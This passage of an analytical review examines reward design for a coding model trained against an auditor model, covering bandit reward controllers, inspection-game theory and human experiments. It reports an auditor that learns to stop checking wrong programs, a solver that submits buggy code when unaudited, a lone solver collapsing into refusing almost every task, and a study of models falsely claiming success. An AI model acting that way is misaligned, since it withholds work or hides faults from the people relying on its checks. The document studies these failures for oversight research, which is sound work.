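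If an auditor cannot tell good programs from bad, each group for a bad program pushes it toward auditing as strongly as each group for a good program pushes it away. These effects therefore cancel out when half the work is bad, whatever the values of r_catch and r_fp, as long as catches still raise the auditor's reward and false positives lower it. Raising r_catch increases good work in the equilibrium formula, but it would have no effect here.

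The experiment's reward table also had other outcomes, such as invalid assertions and challenges that missed the bug, so the reward sizes still had some influence. A developer could restore their full effect by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. A very large penalty would then cause very large updates, which can destabilise training.

### Reward design as a two-level problem

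A principal therefore cannot simply read good rewards off the equilibrium formulas. Agarwal and colleagues treat the choice as a *bilevel* problem, in which one optimisation contains another. At the lower level, the solver and auditor adapt to a reward profile r and end up with parameters θ₁*(r) and θ₂*(r). At the upper level, the principal looks for the profile that maximises

Φ(r) = W(θ₁*(r), θ₂*(r)),

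where W is the principal value of the resulting behaviour. The principal has no formula for Φ and can only try a profile and measure what happens. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. A *controller* selects a reward profile.
2. The solver and auditor train on that profile for a set number of steps.
3. The principal runs both models on fresh tasks, without training them, and averages its values for the outcomes.
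4. The controller records this estimate, and the next round continues from the current models.

The outer loop has to be slower than the training inside it. If the profile changes before the models have adapted, the estimate mostly reflects behaviour they learned under an earlier profile. A single-seed comparison in the coding experiment is consistent with this, since 40 long rounds ended at a higher principal value than 160 short ones.

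Cycling makes the estimates hard to interpret even when the outer loop is slow. Φ is defined on the assumption that the models settle, but in the loop described earlier, the same profile could score 0.28 or −0.34 depending on when the principal measured it. The controller would then respond to a stage of the cycle as if it were a property of the profile. Averaging the estimate over several checkpoints within a round should reduce this error.

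Agarwal and colleagues also argue that changing the rewards can keep the models near the principal's favourite point, where all work is good and nobody audits it. I find this hard to reconcile with a slow outer loop. No reward profile makes that point an equilibrium while there is any temptation, so models with time to adapt will leave it. The controller would have to change the rewards before the models drifted away, and fast changes make the estimates unreliable.

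### The bandit controller

Choosing between profiles of unknown value is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler choosing among several slot machines. The controller must divide its rounds between profiles that have done well and profiles it knows little about. Agarwal and colleagues use *discounted Thompson sampling*, which handles this by adding more randomness to the scores of less familiar profiles.

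For each profile a, the controller keeps a running total S_a and a running count N_a. After a round that produced the estimate y, it updates them:

- S_a becomes γ × S_a + y for the profile it used, and γ × S_a for the others.
- N_a becomes γ × N_a + 1 for the profile it used, and γ × N_a for the others.

It first tries each profile in turn. It then draws a random score for every profile from a normal distribution with mean S_a / N_a and variance σ² / (N_a + 1), and uses the profile with the highest score.

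The discount γ is 0.9 in the coding experiment, so an estimate from ten rounds ago counts about a third as much as a new one. Discounting is useful because a profile's value can change as the models learn. A profile that hasn't been chosen recently keeps its old average, but its count shrinks and its scores become more variable, so it is eventually chosen again.

The drawback of discounting is a short memory. With a discount of 0.9, the total count across all profiles settles at 10, so if the controller uses eight profiles equally often, each has a count of about 1.25. Agarwal and colleagues list σ as 0.55 in their table of settings and 0.65 elsewhere. At 0.55, the random scores have a standard deviation of about 0.37, so an advantage of 0.05 in principal value would hardly affect the controller's choice. In the coding experiment, the controller did use all eight profiles about equally often.

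Standard bandit algorithms are guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best fixed profile in hindsight. This guarantee assumes that the algorithm's earlier choices don't affect later values. Here each round starts from the models the last round produced, so using a different profile earlier would have changed the values in all later rounds. Discounting helps the controller follow changing values but does not restore the guarantee.

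### The toy experiment

Agarwal and colleagues first tried the controller on their toy game, in which each task is easy, medium or hard. The solver sees a noisy estimate of its chance of success and either attempts the task or abstains. If it attempts the task, the auditor sees the same estimate and decides whether to flag the answer. The answer is then correct with a probability that depends on the task's difficulty.

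They compared several bandit algorithms as controllers. All converged in principal value, and Thompson sampling converged early, which is one reason they chose it for the coding experiment.

The result shows that a controller can find useful rewards in a simple setting that leaves out much of the audit game. The solver can choose to attempt a task it may fail, but it cannot choose to do bad work. The auditor has no evidence about the particular answer, so it can flag hard tasks but cannot detect faults in the answer.

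The principal's values also favour odd behaviour in this game. For a task with success probability q, an unflagged attempt is worth 2q − 1 on average, a flagged attempt 0.5 − 0.8q, and an abstention 0.1. Abstaining is best only when q is between 50% and 55%. At q = 10%, the principal scores 0.42 if the solver attempts the task and the auditor flags it, about four times the value of abstaining. A controller that maximised this score would train the solver to attempt hopeless tasks and the auditor to flag them all.

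### Steering learners with payments

Other researchers have proved that a principal can guide learners if stronger assumptions hold. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who watches players repeat a game for T rounds and can pay them. The mediator knows only that the players are no-regret learners.

Any fixed total budget becomes too small if the game goes on long enough, but the average payment per round can shrink towards zero. The mediator pays each player a small bonus for taking their target action and compensates them when the others depart from their target actions, which makes the target action the best choice whatever the others do. In games where everyone moves once and at the same time, the average payment and the distance from the target both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds,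 so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds.

This method requires a pure equilibrium as its target, because players have no reason to leave one and a small bonus is enough to bring them there. The audit game has no pure equilibrium. To keep the solver doing good work without audits, the mediator would have to give it a bonus of at least 0.5 in every round to offset what it could gain from bad work. A developer could give bonuses that large, since rewards in training are only numbers. But the mediator rewards actions it can observe, and the principal cannot observe whether unaudited work is good.

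For mixed equilibria, Zhang and colleagues prove that payments alone sometimes fail and that the mediator must also be able to recommend actions to the players. In the running example, private recommendations could stop the cycling, but only at 45% good work and 25% audits, because the game has no other equilibrium even with recommendations. The principal would still have to change the auditor's rewards to get better work.

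Steering is also harder when players move in sequence, as when an auditor reads a finished answer. If the mediator sees only the moves players actually make, payments with a constant limit per round are not enough, in general, to steer them. If the limit grows over time, the mediator can steer players to a pure equilibrium, but halving the distance from the target takes 256 times as many rounds.

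### Adjusting incentives as agents learn

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) also changes incentives more slowly than the players learn. It bases each player's incentive on the player's *externality*, the difference between how a small change in the player's behaviour affects its own objective and how it affects the system operator's. On a road network, for example, a toll could charge drivers for the delay they cause others. Whenever the incentives and the players' behaviour both stop changing, the resulting equilibrium is also the best outcome for the system. They are guaranteed to settle this way only under further conditions, which the paper verifies for two classes of games, including routing games. To use this rule on a solver, the principal would need to know how much the solver gains from bad work, but the principal cannot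 observe this temptation.

A principal might instead estimate the temptation from the solver's behaviour. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a method in which a planner alternates between incentives that probe the agents' hidden characteristics and incentives that use its current estimate of them. The paper proves that the planner's average regret, measured against a planner with full information, becomes as small as possible in the long run. An auditor could make estimation harder, because its own learning would keep changing how the solver responded to each probe.

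*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) tested a planner that anticipates how its rewards will change the learners' parameters. The planner got learners to cooperate in simple games where they would otherwise tend to betray each other. In some games, cooperation lasted after the planner stopped intervening, while others needed continued but shrinking incentives. The audit game would probably need permanent incentives, since the temptation to misbehave remains however well the solver has behaved.

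None of these guarantees covers language models trained against each other, and Agarwal and colleagues claim no convergence guarantee for their own method. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update on one task can change its behaviour on others. GRPO may not even meet the basic no-regret assumption, because at low audit rates its average update can favour bad work even when good work earns more reward.

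## Behavioural experiments with people and with prompted models

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) tested the paradox of penalties in a laboratory by varying the punishment in a game played by 196 people, who could either steal money from one another or act as inspectors. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) analysed the same experiments and compared the results with those of simulated players.

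### Heavier punishment

The participants, students at the University of Leipzig, first earned money in a knowledge quiz. A random draw then made half of them potential thieves and half inspectors for all 30 rounds. Each round had new groups of two potential thieves, who could steal from each other, and two inspectors, who each watched one of them. A thief gained 5 points from a theft, and the victim lost 10. An inspector gave up 5 points to inspect and received 10 if the inspection exposed a theft, in which case the thief lost either 6 or 25 points. The punishment rose from 6 to 25 points after round 15 in half of the sessions and fell from 25 to 6 in the other half.

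In the notation of the audit game, the temptation is 5, the penalty gap is 6 or 25 depending on the punishment, r_catch is 10, r_audit is 5 and r_fp is zero. In the mixed equilibrium, the theft rate is therefore 50% under both punishments, while the inspection rate falls from 83% with the smaller gap to 20% with the larger one. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the 15 rounds in each condition.

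| Sessions | Punishment | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light punishment first | 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Light punishment first | 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| Heavy punishment first | 25 | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| Heavy punishment first | 6 | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

Inspectors inspected less when the punishment was heavy, as the theory predicts. But thieves also stole less, while the theory predicts no change in theft. In slides that Rauhut presented in 2006, a preliminary regression estimated that heavy punishment reduced theft by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15, compared with equilibrium predictions of 0 and 63. In Rauhut and Junker's later regression, heavy punishment reduced the odds of a given person stealing by about 65%.

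The two departures from the theory are connected, because inspectors changed their behaviour by only about a quarter of the predicted amount, which left theft profitable under the light punishment and unprofitable under the heavy one. In the sessions that began with light punishment, inspectors checked about 52% of the time and thieves gained an average of 1.9 points per theft. After the punishment rose, the inspection rate was about 35% and thieves lost an average of 3.8 points per theft. The thieves were responding to the inspection rate they actually faced, in line with Becker's inequality, though many still stole when theft lost them points on average.

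When inspectors barely react to the penalty, the effect is much the same as fixing the audit rate in advance, and under a fixed rate a heavier penalty deters theft. The experiment therefore contradicts the assumption that human inspectors adjust fully, but not the logic of the paradox. Inspectors may have reacted so little partly because their stakes were small, since their points were worth a fifth as much as a thief's. An inspection cost 10 cents and a catch paid 20, while a theft brought in 50.

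Another possible reason is that each punishment lasted only 15 rounds. Rauhut fitted a learning model called *fictitious play*, in which each player responds to the average of opponents' past actions, and found that people learn slowly in this game. In the sessions that began with light punishment, theft was still rising by about 19 points per 15 rounds, after controlling for the change of punishment. Tsebelis had said that heavier penalties would reduce violations for a while, and 15 rounds could easily fall within that period. A training run with thousands of updates gives the auditor far longer to adjust.

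#### When the experimenter fixes the odds

If the thieves' response to a sluggish inspector explains the result, deterrence should be even clearer with no inspector. In *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis*, Hörisch and Strassmair (2008) let people steal from another participant's earnings, with the probability and size of the punishment set by the experimenters. Comparing different people under different incentives, they found that people stole more as the deterrent incentives increased, except when those incentives were very strong.

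Some participants, classed as selfish in the study, behaved as Becker's theory predicts, so the reversal must have come from the others. People bring ideas about fairness to an experiment, and a threat can change how they see the situation. I would not assume that a trained solver would show the same reversal, because reward-based training does not require the model to see the penalty as a threat. The reversal could be relevant to a model that only reads about the penalty in a prompt.

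### Noise as an explanation

Rauhut and Junker put the effect of punishment on theft down to *bounded rationality*, meaning that people reason with limited information and make imperfect decisions. They tested the idea on simulated players who knew nothing of their opponents' payoffs. Each player kept a running average of how often it had met thefts or inspections, and chose whichever action that average made more profitable. The simulations then mixed random noise into this calculation in one of two ways:

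- In the *bounded learning* model, the noise affects only the player's estimate of what opponents do.
- In the *bounded decision-making* model, the noise affects the whole comparison between the two actions.

Without noise, the simulated players reproduced the paradox. Theft and inspection oscillated widely, but their averages matched the mixed equilibrium, so heavier punishment reduced average inspection and did not change average theft. These players resemble models in training more closely than the students do, because they also learn from results without knowing the other side's rewards.

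Noise weakened the paradox in both models. In the first, the noise is in a player's estimate of the inspection rate. If that estimate is pure guesswork, only the player's own payoffs guide its choice, and theft moves to 83% under the light punishment and 20% under the heavy one. In the second, noise in the whole decision pulls both theft and inspection towards 50%. Inspection is then below the equilibrium when punishment is light and above it when punishment is heavy, which makes theft more attractive in the first case and less attractive in the second. The second model gave rates similar to the students' when about half the decision was left to chance, but the first did not at any level of noise.

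The fit is suggestive, but it does not establish how the students made their choices. Rauhut and Junker judged the fit by whether the simulated rates fell within the observed ranges, and they acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of noise they chose. Boredom, or a habit of inspecting about half the time, could also move the rates towards 50%.

### Stronger rewards for inspectors

The same theory implies that paying inspectors more for each catch should reduce violations without changing how often they inspect. In slides from 2006, Rauhut recommended strong incentives for inspectors and outlined an experiment with medium punishment and widely varying rewards. He tested the prediction with 200 people in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (2015), again dividing them into inspectors and citizens who could steal from each other.

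Stronger rewards for inspectors reduced theft and led to more inspection. The reduction in theft supports changing the auditor's rewards rather than the solver's penalty. Rauhut distinguishes a *strategic incentive effect*, in which a player's incentives change the opponent's behaviour, from an *own incentive effect*, in which they change the player's own behaviour. The equilibrium contains only the strategic effect, but people showed both. A principal that relied on the equilibrium formula would therefore underestimate the number of audits.

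Trained models could show both effects without sharing human psychology, because a KL penalty pulls a policy back towards its starting behaviour, much as noise pulled the simulated players towards 50%. The table below shows the running example with a KL penalty of weight 0.25 and two models that start by choosing each action half the time. The figures are for the point where the rewards and the penalty balance.

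| Rewards | Good work, no KL penalty | Audits, no KL penalty | Good work, KL penalty | Audits, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 45% | 25% | 57% | 28% |
| Penalty gap of 4 instead of 2 | 45% | 12.5% | 65% | 16% |
| r_catch of 2 instead of 1 | 63% | 25% | 69% | 35% |

With the KL penalty, doubling the penalty gap reduces both bad work and audits, as in Rauhut's first experiment. Doubling the catch reward reduces bad work and increases audits, as in the second. The KL penalty, a training setting that developers usually choose for other reasons, may therefore affect how strongly a solver responds to its own penalty. The coding experiment used no KL penalty, so it would not show this effect.

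### Fines and bonuses

Bonuses for good behaviour and fines for bad behaviour both widen the penalty gap, but they can affect the auditor differently if the auditor pays the bonus or keeps the fine. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues compared the two in *Inducing Good Behaviour*, using a game in which a worker chose high or low effort and an employer simultaneously decided whether to inspect.

The working paper *Encouraging compliance* (2012) explains that standard theory predicts fines for bad behaviour will reduce violations but bonuses for good behaviour will increase them. The running example gives the same prediction if the fines and bonuses are transfers between the agent and the auditor. A fine that the auditor keeps raises its catch reward and so increases good work, as in the tax game. If the auditor instead gives the agent a bonus of 1 whenever it audits good work, r_fp effectively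 becomes 2, and good work falls from 45% to 30%. Audits also fall, from 25% to 17%, because the bonus widens the penalty gap.

In the experiment, fines reduced violations as the theory predicts, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted. Joint earnings were 19% higher with fines than with bonuses. When employers could impose fines, they did better but workers earned less.

A developer can avoid the predicted harm from bonuses by rewarding the solver without lowering the auditor's score. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about bonuses in training than its headline result suggests. The more useful lesson is that a principal should check whether rewarding one model also changes the other's reward.

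Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) got a different result when they compared rewards with sanctions in repeated inspection games. The two reduced shirking equally well when employers could use them only after an inspection. When employers could use them without inspecting, rewards worked better, and employers with access to both relied mainly on rewards.

The worker may be returning a favour in later rounds, or working to keep the favours coming. Like Bianco's argument about repeated play, this would matter mainly for an agent whose reward covers many audited tasks. In a single round, an unconditional bonus would raise the solver's reward equally for good and bad work, leaving its margin unchanged.

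### Models that only read about the incentives

A language model can also take part in such an experiment without training. The experimenter would state the audit probability and the penalty in the prompt, vary both, and count how often the model complies. A search found no studies of this kind with a clear design. The closest, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), measures how models respond to mentions of a bonus but varies neither an audit probability nor a penalty.

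Su mainly proposes a system that would give a long-running personal agent more resources and permissions as its record improves. The paper also reports 240 runs of real models on 60 tasks with answers that a program could check. Half the runs used a neutral prompt, and the other half used a prompt stating that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. Separately, half the runs used one fixed model with a single attempt, while the other half sent the more valuable tasks to a more expensive model with a larger thinking budget and allowed a retry after failure.

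| Prompt | Resources | Verified success | Claimed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Fixed | 90% | 90% |
| Bonus and employment | Fixed | 87% | 88% |
| Neutral | Increased | 100% | 100% |
| Bonus and employment | Increased | 100% | 100% |

Su correctly concludes that the wording had no detectable effect, but the test was weak. Almost all the failures came from 15 scheduling tasks, where the fixed model solved nine with the neutral prompt and eight with the other. The models also had little to gain by cheating on short tasks that a program would check. Su acknowledges that their near-perfect honesty may not carry over to long tasks in which an agent reports on its own work.

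The improvement with more resources is not evidence of a response to incentives either, because a more capable model with more time and a second attempt should solve more scheduling problems regardless of the reward.

In Su's simulation, the full system reduces the share of false success claims from 33% to 11.5%. The simulated agent is a set of equations, one of which makes false claims less likely as verification increases. The simulation can show what follows from that assumption but cannot test whether language models behave that way.

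Prompted incentives can change behaviour when the model can easily choose to act differently, as when GPT-5-mini declined questions in the test by Kalai and colleagues. In contrast, failing to find a free slot in several calendars was probably a limit of ability. A useful audit experiment would need tasks that test the model's choices, such as whether to admit that a test failed, and enough of them to detect a modest change.

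Even a well-designed experiment of this sort would measure how an already trained model interprets a description of incentives, not what happens when the incentives change the model's parameters. For instance, a 1% chance of losing 100 points and a 50% chance of losing 2 have the same expected loss, and a model that reads both descriptions may treat them alike, but training with each penalty may have different effects. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) trained models under audits and found that frequent mild penalties worked better than rare severe ones with the same expected loss.

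## Experiment: a coding model and its auditor trained together

Agarwal and colleagues tested what rewards do when they change a model's parameters by training both the agent and its auditor. They used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, an open-weight coding model with seven billion parameters. One copy, the solver, learned to write Python programs, and the other learned to challenge them. When the rewards changed during training, the solver ended up submitting about half as many wrong programs as it did with the best fixed rewards, though it is less clear whether the changing rewards caused the improvement.

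### Two models and a one-line test

The 3,609 training tasks came from three public benchmarks, about nine in ten from APPS, a large collection of coding problems. The solver answered each task with a program or an abstention marker, and the auditor could challenge a program with a single assertion. For example, if a function should return the largest number in a list, a good assertion might check that the list −3, −1 gives −1, because a program that starts its search from zero would wrongly return zero.

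Each run had 80 rounds. In each round, the solver trained for 75 steps while the auditor stayed fixed, and then the auditor trained for 75 steps on programs from the updated solver. Before the next round, the bandit controller picked a reward profile. The auditor trained only on complete programs, so it learned nothing from tasks on which the solver always abstained.

These are the rewards in the default profile.

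| Model | Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | Correct program | 1.0 |
| Solver | Wrong program, caught | −1.0 |
| Solver | Wrong program, missed | 0.1 |
| Solver | Abstains | 0.1 |
| Auditor | Assertion exposes a bug | 1.0 |
| Auditor | Assertion fails on a correct program | −1.0 |
| Auditor | Assertion misses the bug | −0.15 |
| Auditor | Assertion that a correct program passes | 0 |
| Auditor | Declines to challenge a correct program | 0.05 |
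| Auditor | Declines to challenge a wrong program | 0 |
| Auditor | Unusable output | −2.0 |

One more entry, also zero by default, applies when an assertion reveals a bug in a program that had passed the reference tests. No entry penalizes the auditor simply for auditing. The closest thing to a penalty is the 0.05 reward it misses when it challenges a correct program.

### Eight reward profiles

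The other seven profiles each change a few of these entries. The middle columns below, calculated from the solver's rewards, show how likely success must be for an attempt to have a higher expected reward than abstaining. The first is for an auditor that never challenges anything, and the second is for one that catches every bug.

| Profile | Main changes to the default | Attempt above: silent auditor | Attempt above: perfect auditor | Rounds used |
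|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | None | 0% | 55% | 9 |
| Medium abstention | Abstaining earns the solver 0.2 | 11% | 60% | 8 |
| High abstention | Abstaining earns the solver 0.55 | 50% | 78% | 11 |
| Strict on the solver | Caught bug −1.8, missed bug −0.2 | 25% | 68% | 10 |
| Lenient on the solver | Caught bug −0.4, missed bug 0.35 | always attempt | 36% | 11 |
| Audit-seeking | Catch 1.7, false positive −0.55, declining on a wrong program −0.2 | 0% | 55% | 10 |
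| Averse to false positives | Catch 0.75, false positive −1.7 | 0% | 55% | 11 |
| Silent-failure penalty | Missed bug costs the solver 0.55; declining on a wrong program costs the auditor 0.35 | 42% | 55% | 10 |

Under the default profile, the solver has no reason to abstain if the auditor never challenges anything. Four of the other profiles give it a reason to abstain on hard tasks even then. The controller used those four in 39 of the 80 rounds.

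Agarwal and colleagues compared the adaptive run with three baselines:

- *Fixed default* trained both models on the default profile throughout.
- *Fixed binary* trained both models with rewards of only 0 or 1. The solver earned 1 for a correct program. The auditor earned 1 for a catch or for an assertion that a correct program passed, and nothing for declining.
- *Solver only* trained the solver alone, with 1 for a correct program and 0 for everything else, including abstention.

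In the solver-only run, the solver trained for 150 steps per round, so the total number of training steps matched that of two-model training. Two-model training still used more compute, because it also needs the auditor's outputs and more runs in the sandbox.

### Fewer wrong programs, mostly through abstention

On 200 held-out tasks, the share of the solver's responses that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% over the adaptive run. The baselines finished between 59.8% and 62.2%. Solver-only training improved results on the training tasks, but its success rate on held-out attempts peaked at round 4 and then stayed roughly flat.

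The first version of the paper reported a smaller effect, a fall from 64.25% to 41.0%, compared with 60.0% for the best baseline. That is a 32% reduction relative to the baseline, the figure co-author Elad Hazan gave when he introduced the work online. The newest figures give a 52% reduction. The newest evaluation samples eight programs per task instead of two, which makes the estimate steadier but is unlikely to shift it by 12 percentage points. Both versions print the same record of the controller's choices, which suggests they describe the same training run. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than either version makes it look.

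These percentages count wrong programs among all responses, so a solver can lower them by writing better programs or by abstaining. To separate the two, Agarwal and colleagues blocked the final solver's abstention marker, forcing it to attempt every task. Its forced answers failed on 58% of all validation tasks, and on 86% of those where it would otherwise have abstained. The solver therefore abstained selectively, mainly on tasks it would have got wrong.

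In the same test, the final solver was wrong 58% of the time when forced to answer everything, compared with 62% at the start, so the improvement came mostly from greater caution and only slightly from better programming. If forced answers are about as good as voluntary ones, the solver abstained on roughly a third of the validation tasks, including about one task in twenty where it would have written a correct program. Overall, this is better for a principal that would rather receive no program than a wrong one.

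#### On unfamiliar tasks

LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems, is much harder for this model. On 400 of its tasks, the adaptively trained solver gave wrong programs in 56.75% of its responses, compared with 84.0% for the fixed-binary solver and 85.25% for the original model. The adaptively trained solver's overall pass rate stayed close to the original model's.

Even so, the adaptive pair did not achieve the highest principal value there. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver abstaining more often, as it had learned to do on a different mix of tasks. They suggest that further training on the new tasks could recalibrate it.

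Miscalibration is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the lower score. In the forced-answer test, 99% of the solver's answers failed on the LiveCodeBench tasks where it would have abstained, so it was almost always right to abstain. Replacing those abstentions with attempts could still raise the principal value, because a caught bug is worth more to the principal than an abstention, but only if the auditor caught more than about 73% of the wrong programs. The lower score probably has more to do with the generous value placed on caught bugs, or with the auditor catching fewer of them, than with excessive caution. The adaptive run did end with fewer catches, at least on the training tasks.

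### How the fixed-default run failed

The principal value stayed negative throughout the fixed-default run. By round 46, the auditor was declining to challenge 99.7% of programs, and the pair's principal value on the validation tasks was −0.166. The final pair scored −0.7475 on LiveCodeBench, so at least about three-quarters of its responses contained bugs that the auditor missed.

The solver guessed because the auditor flagged no bugs. When the auditor missed a bug, the solver earned 0.1, the same as for abstaining, so attempting a problem could not leave it worse off than abstaining.

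The reason the auditor stopped is less clear. According to the paper, as the solver became more competent and correct programs became common, the default rewards gave the auditor too little incentive to keep looking. Agarwal and colleagues call this a direct instance of their central claim that the incentive to monitor a solver weakens when it looks safer.

The numbers don't fit that account very well. When the auditor is silent and the solver rarely abstains, the principal value is roughly the share of correct programs minus the share of wrong ones, so a value of −0.166 corresponds to about 42% correct and 58% wrong. At the end of the run, 59.8% of responses were still wrong. The solver may have done better on the training tasks, which the auditor learned from, but on the validation tasks the auditor had many wrong programs left to catch.

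Another candidate is the reward table's penalty of 2.0 for unusable output, which is twice the size of any other default reward. Suppose 60% of the programs in a batch are wrong, and the auditor's assertions expose half the bugs and wrongly fail a fifth of the correct programs. The auditor would earn about 0.18 per program by challenging everything and 0.02 by declining everything. That advantage would disappear if just over 7% of its outputs were unusable. A seven-billion-parameter model that must produce exactly one valid line of test code might well fail that often early in training.

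The fixed-binary run is consistent with this, since it had no penalty for unusable output and its auditor stayed active. But that auditor also earned nothing by declining and could earn 1 by writing an assertion that a correct program passed, so it had a reason to write one whether or not it suspected a bug. The runs differ in too many rewards to show which of them mattered.

Whatever first led the auditor to stop issuing challenges, GRPO would have made the behavior hard to reverse. If the auditor declines 99.7% of the time, only about 2% of its groups of eight responses contain any challenge, so training rarely has a successful one to reinforce.

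None of the runs changed the solver's penalty while holding the other rewards fixed, so the failure does not test the paradox of penalties, which predicts what happens when that penalty rises. It better supports the more modest claim that a plausible-looking set of fixed rewards can silence an auditor even when more than half of the work is bad.

### When a lone solver earns a reward for abstaining

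Much of the adaptive run's success came from abstention, but rewarding a solver directly for abstaining, without an auditor, made it abstain on almost every task. In an extra run, Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone with a reward of 1 for a correct program, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong program. After training, it abstained on 97.5% of the validation tasks, solved 1.5% and got 1.0% wrong. On LiveCodeBench it abstained on all 400 tasks.

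On average, however, attempting the task has the higher expected reward. This holds whenever the chance of success is above 10%, and the original model could solve roughly a third of the validation tasks. Becker's model therefore predicts that an offender would have kept trying.

GRPO's scaling may explain the collapse. Suppose the solver writes seven wrong programs for a hard task and abstains in the eighth response. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, so the abstention receives a training signal of +2.65. A single correct program in its place would have received the same signal, even though its reward is ten times as large. Hard tasks therefore push the solver towards abstaining as strongly as a rare success would push it towards solving. Because the same parameters handle every task, the solver can also start abstaining on tasks it could have solved.

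The collapse also sustains itself, because at 97.5% abstention about 82% of groups consist of eight abstentions and produce no signal. The pressure to abstain is weaker under the default profile with an auditor. There, a missed bug earns the same 0.1 as an abstention, so abstaining on hard tasks earns more only when the auditor catches something.

Che and colleagues (2026) report a related result, which Agarwal and colleagues cite among several studies where a fixed reward for abstaining led models to refuse almost always. The remedies in that literature adjust the reward during training or tie it to what the model can do.

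An awkward consequence of the principal's values is that the collapsed solver, which abstains on nearly everything, outranks two of the baselines that trained an auditor. Its principal value is about 0.10, while the fixed-default pair's stayed negative and the fixed-binary pair's stayed near zero. The final adaptive pair achieved roughly twice the collapsed solver's value in a separate evaluation.

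### Did the controller's choices matter?

Agarwal and colleagues say the adaptive run succeeded because the controller selected rewards that led the two models to a better outcome. That explanation is right only if the controller could distinguish good profiles from bad ones.

There is little sign that it could. Its final estimates of the eight profiles ranged from 0.260 to 0.278, a spread of less than 0.018, while the random variation in its choices was around twenty times as large. It used each profile in 8 to 11 rounds, more evenly than a random draw usually would, so it seems to have rotated through the list.

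Rotating the profiles might still be useful. A round that penalises the auditor for declining on wrong programs could counteract default rewards that were teaching it to decline, and a round with a higher reward for abstaining could restrain a solver that had begun to guess. If that is what happened, a developer could get the benefit by shuffling the profiles, without estimating anything. The obvious control is a run that picks profiles at random, but even the newest version of the paper doesn't include one.

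The comparison of round lengths doesn't show whether the controller chose profiles well either. The run with 40 long rounds did better than the main run with 80, but its controller had the fewest chances to learn which profiles worked and spent eight of its rounds trying each profile once. Longer exposure to each profile would explain the result even if the controller chose poorly.

#### The average profile

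After Hazan introduced the work online, a reader asked why the fixed default should count as a strong baseline. The paper bases this claim on the default ranking third of eight profiles in the controller's estimates. The reader pointed out that those estimates came from models trained under all the other profiles as well, so they don't show how the default would perform alone. He suggested averaging the profiles, weighted by how often the controller had used each one, and training on that average as a fixed reward.

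The average is easy to calculate from the published tables.

| Reward | Default | Average over the 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Solver abstains | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Solver's bug missed | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Solver's bug caught | −1.00 | −1.02 |
| Auditor declines on a wrong program | 0 | −0.07 |
| Auditor's unusable output | −2.00 | −1.64 |

Most of the changes are small, but the first two matter. When the auditor is silent, the default makes every attempt worthwhile, while the average profile makes an attempt worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 16%. The average profile also slightly penalizes the auditor for staying silent about bad work. Using it as a fixed reward might have avoided much of the failure seen with the fixed default. It would not reproduce the adaptive run exactly, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a sequence of profiles can have a different effect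 from their average.

Hazan called the average a good suggestion that they could add to the experiments, though he did not expect it to change the results. He said the conclusion would stand even if the average performed well, because nobody could find it without first running the controller. That would be persuasive if the controller had strongly favoured some profiles, but it used all eight about equally. A plain average of the eight therefore gives almost the same rewards, 0.17 for abstaining and 0.01 for a missed bug, and a developer could calculate it before any training. Hazan also described the default as the controller's most popular profile, but it was the second least used.

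The reader proposed another useful test, which the paper's ablations do not include: take a well-performing pair, hold the rewards fixed and keep training. If performance fell, then recovered once the controller resumed adjusting the rewards, that would support the claim that changing rewards can hold the models at a point they would otherwise leave.

All the comparisons also rest on one training run per method. The gap between 28.6% and 59.8% is too large to come from the choice of validation tasks, but repeated runs of the same training can produce quite different results, especially when training can end with a silent auditor or a solver that always abstains. Agarwal and colleagues mention additional seeds among their development runs but don't report them all. If the auditor stayed active in two or three repeats of the fixed-default run, the comparison would look very different.

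### How much the auditor contributed

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the final solver and auditor worked only with each other. They took eight checkpoints of each from the adaptive run and evaluated all 64 combinations. The table shows the principal value for nine of them.

| | Auditor, round 0 | Auditor, round 22 | Auditor, round 79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, round 0 | −0.053 | 0.078 | 0.085 |
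| Solver, round 22 | 0.010 | 0.202 | 0.120 |
| Solver, round 79 | 0.176 | 0.286 | 0.213 |

The final solver does well with every auditor. Even with the earliest auditor, it achieves 0.229 of the 0.266 improvement between the first pair and the last. Training the auditor also helped, mainly early on. Averaged over all eight solvers, the principal value rose from 0.043 with the earliest auditor to 0.197 with the one from round 22, then fell to 0.173 by the end. Each cell is based on 400 responses, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise.

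The grid shows that the solver had not simply adapted to the quirks of one auditor. But every checkpoint comes from the same run, so the results don't show how training with a different auditor would have changed the solver. Training a solver against a fixed auditor would test this.

For scalable oversight, the more interesting case is an auditor weaker than the solver. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the training with a three-billion-parameter auditor and reached a principal value of 0.17. They suggest that the technique might help weaker models oversee stronger ones. The result is encouraging, but the final solver from the main run scored 0.176 with an auditor from the start of training, so the 0.17 could reflect a well-trained solver more than a capable small auditor.

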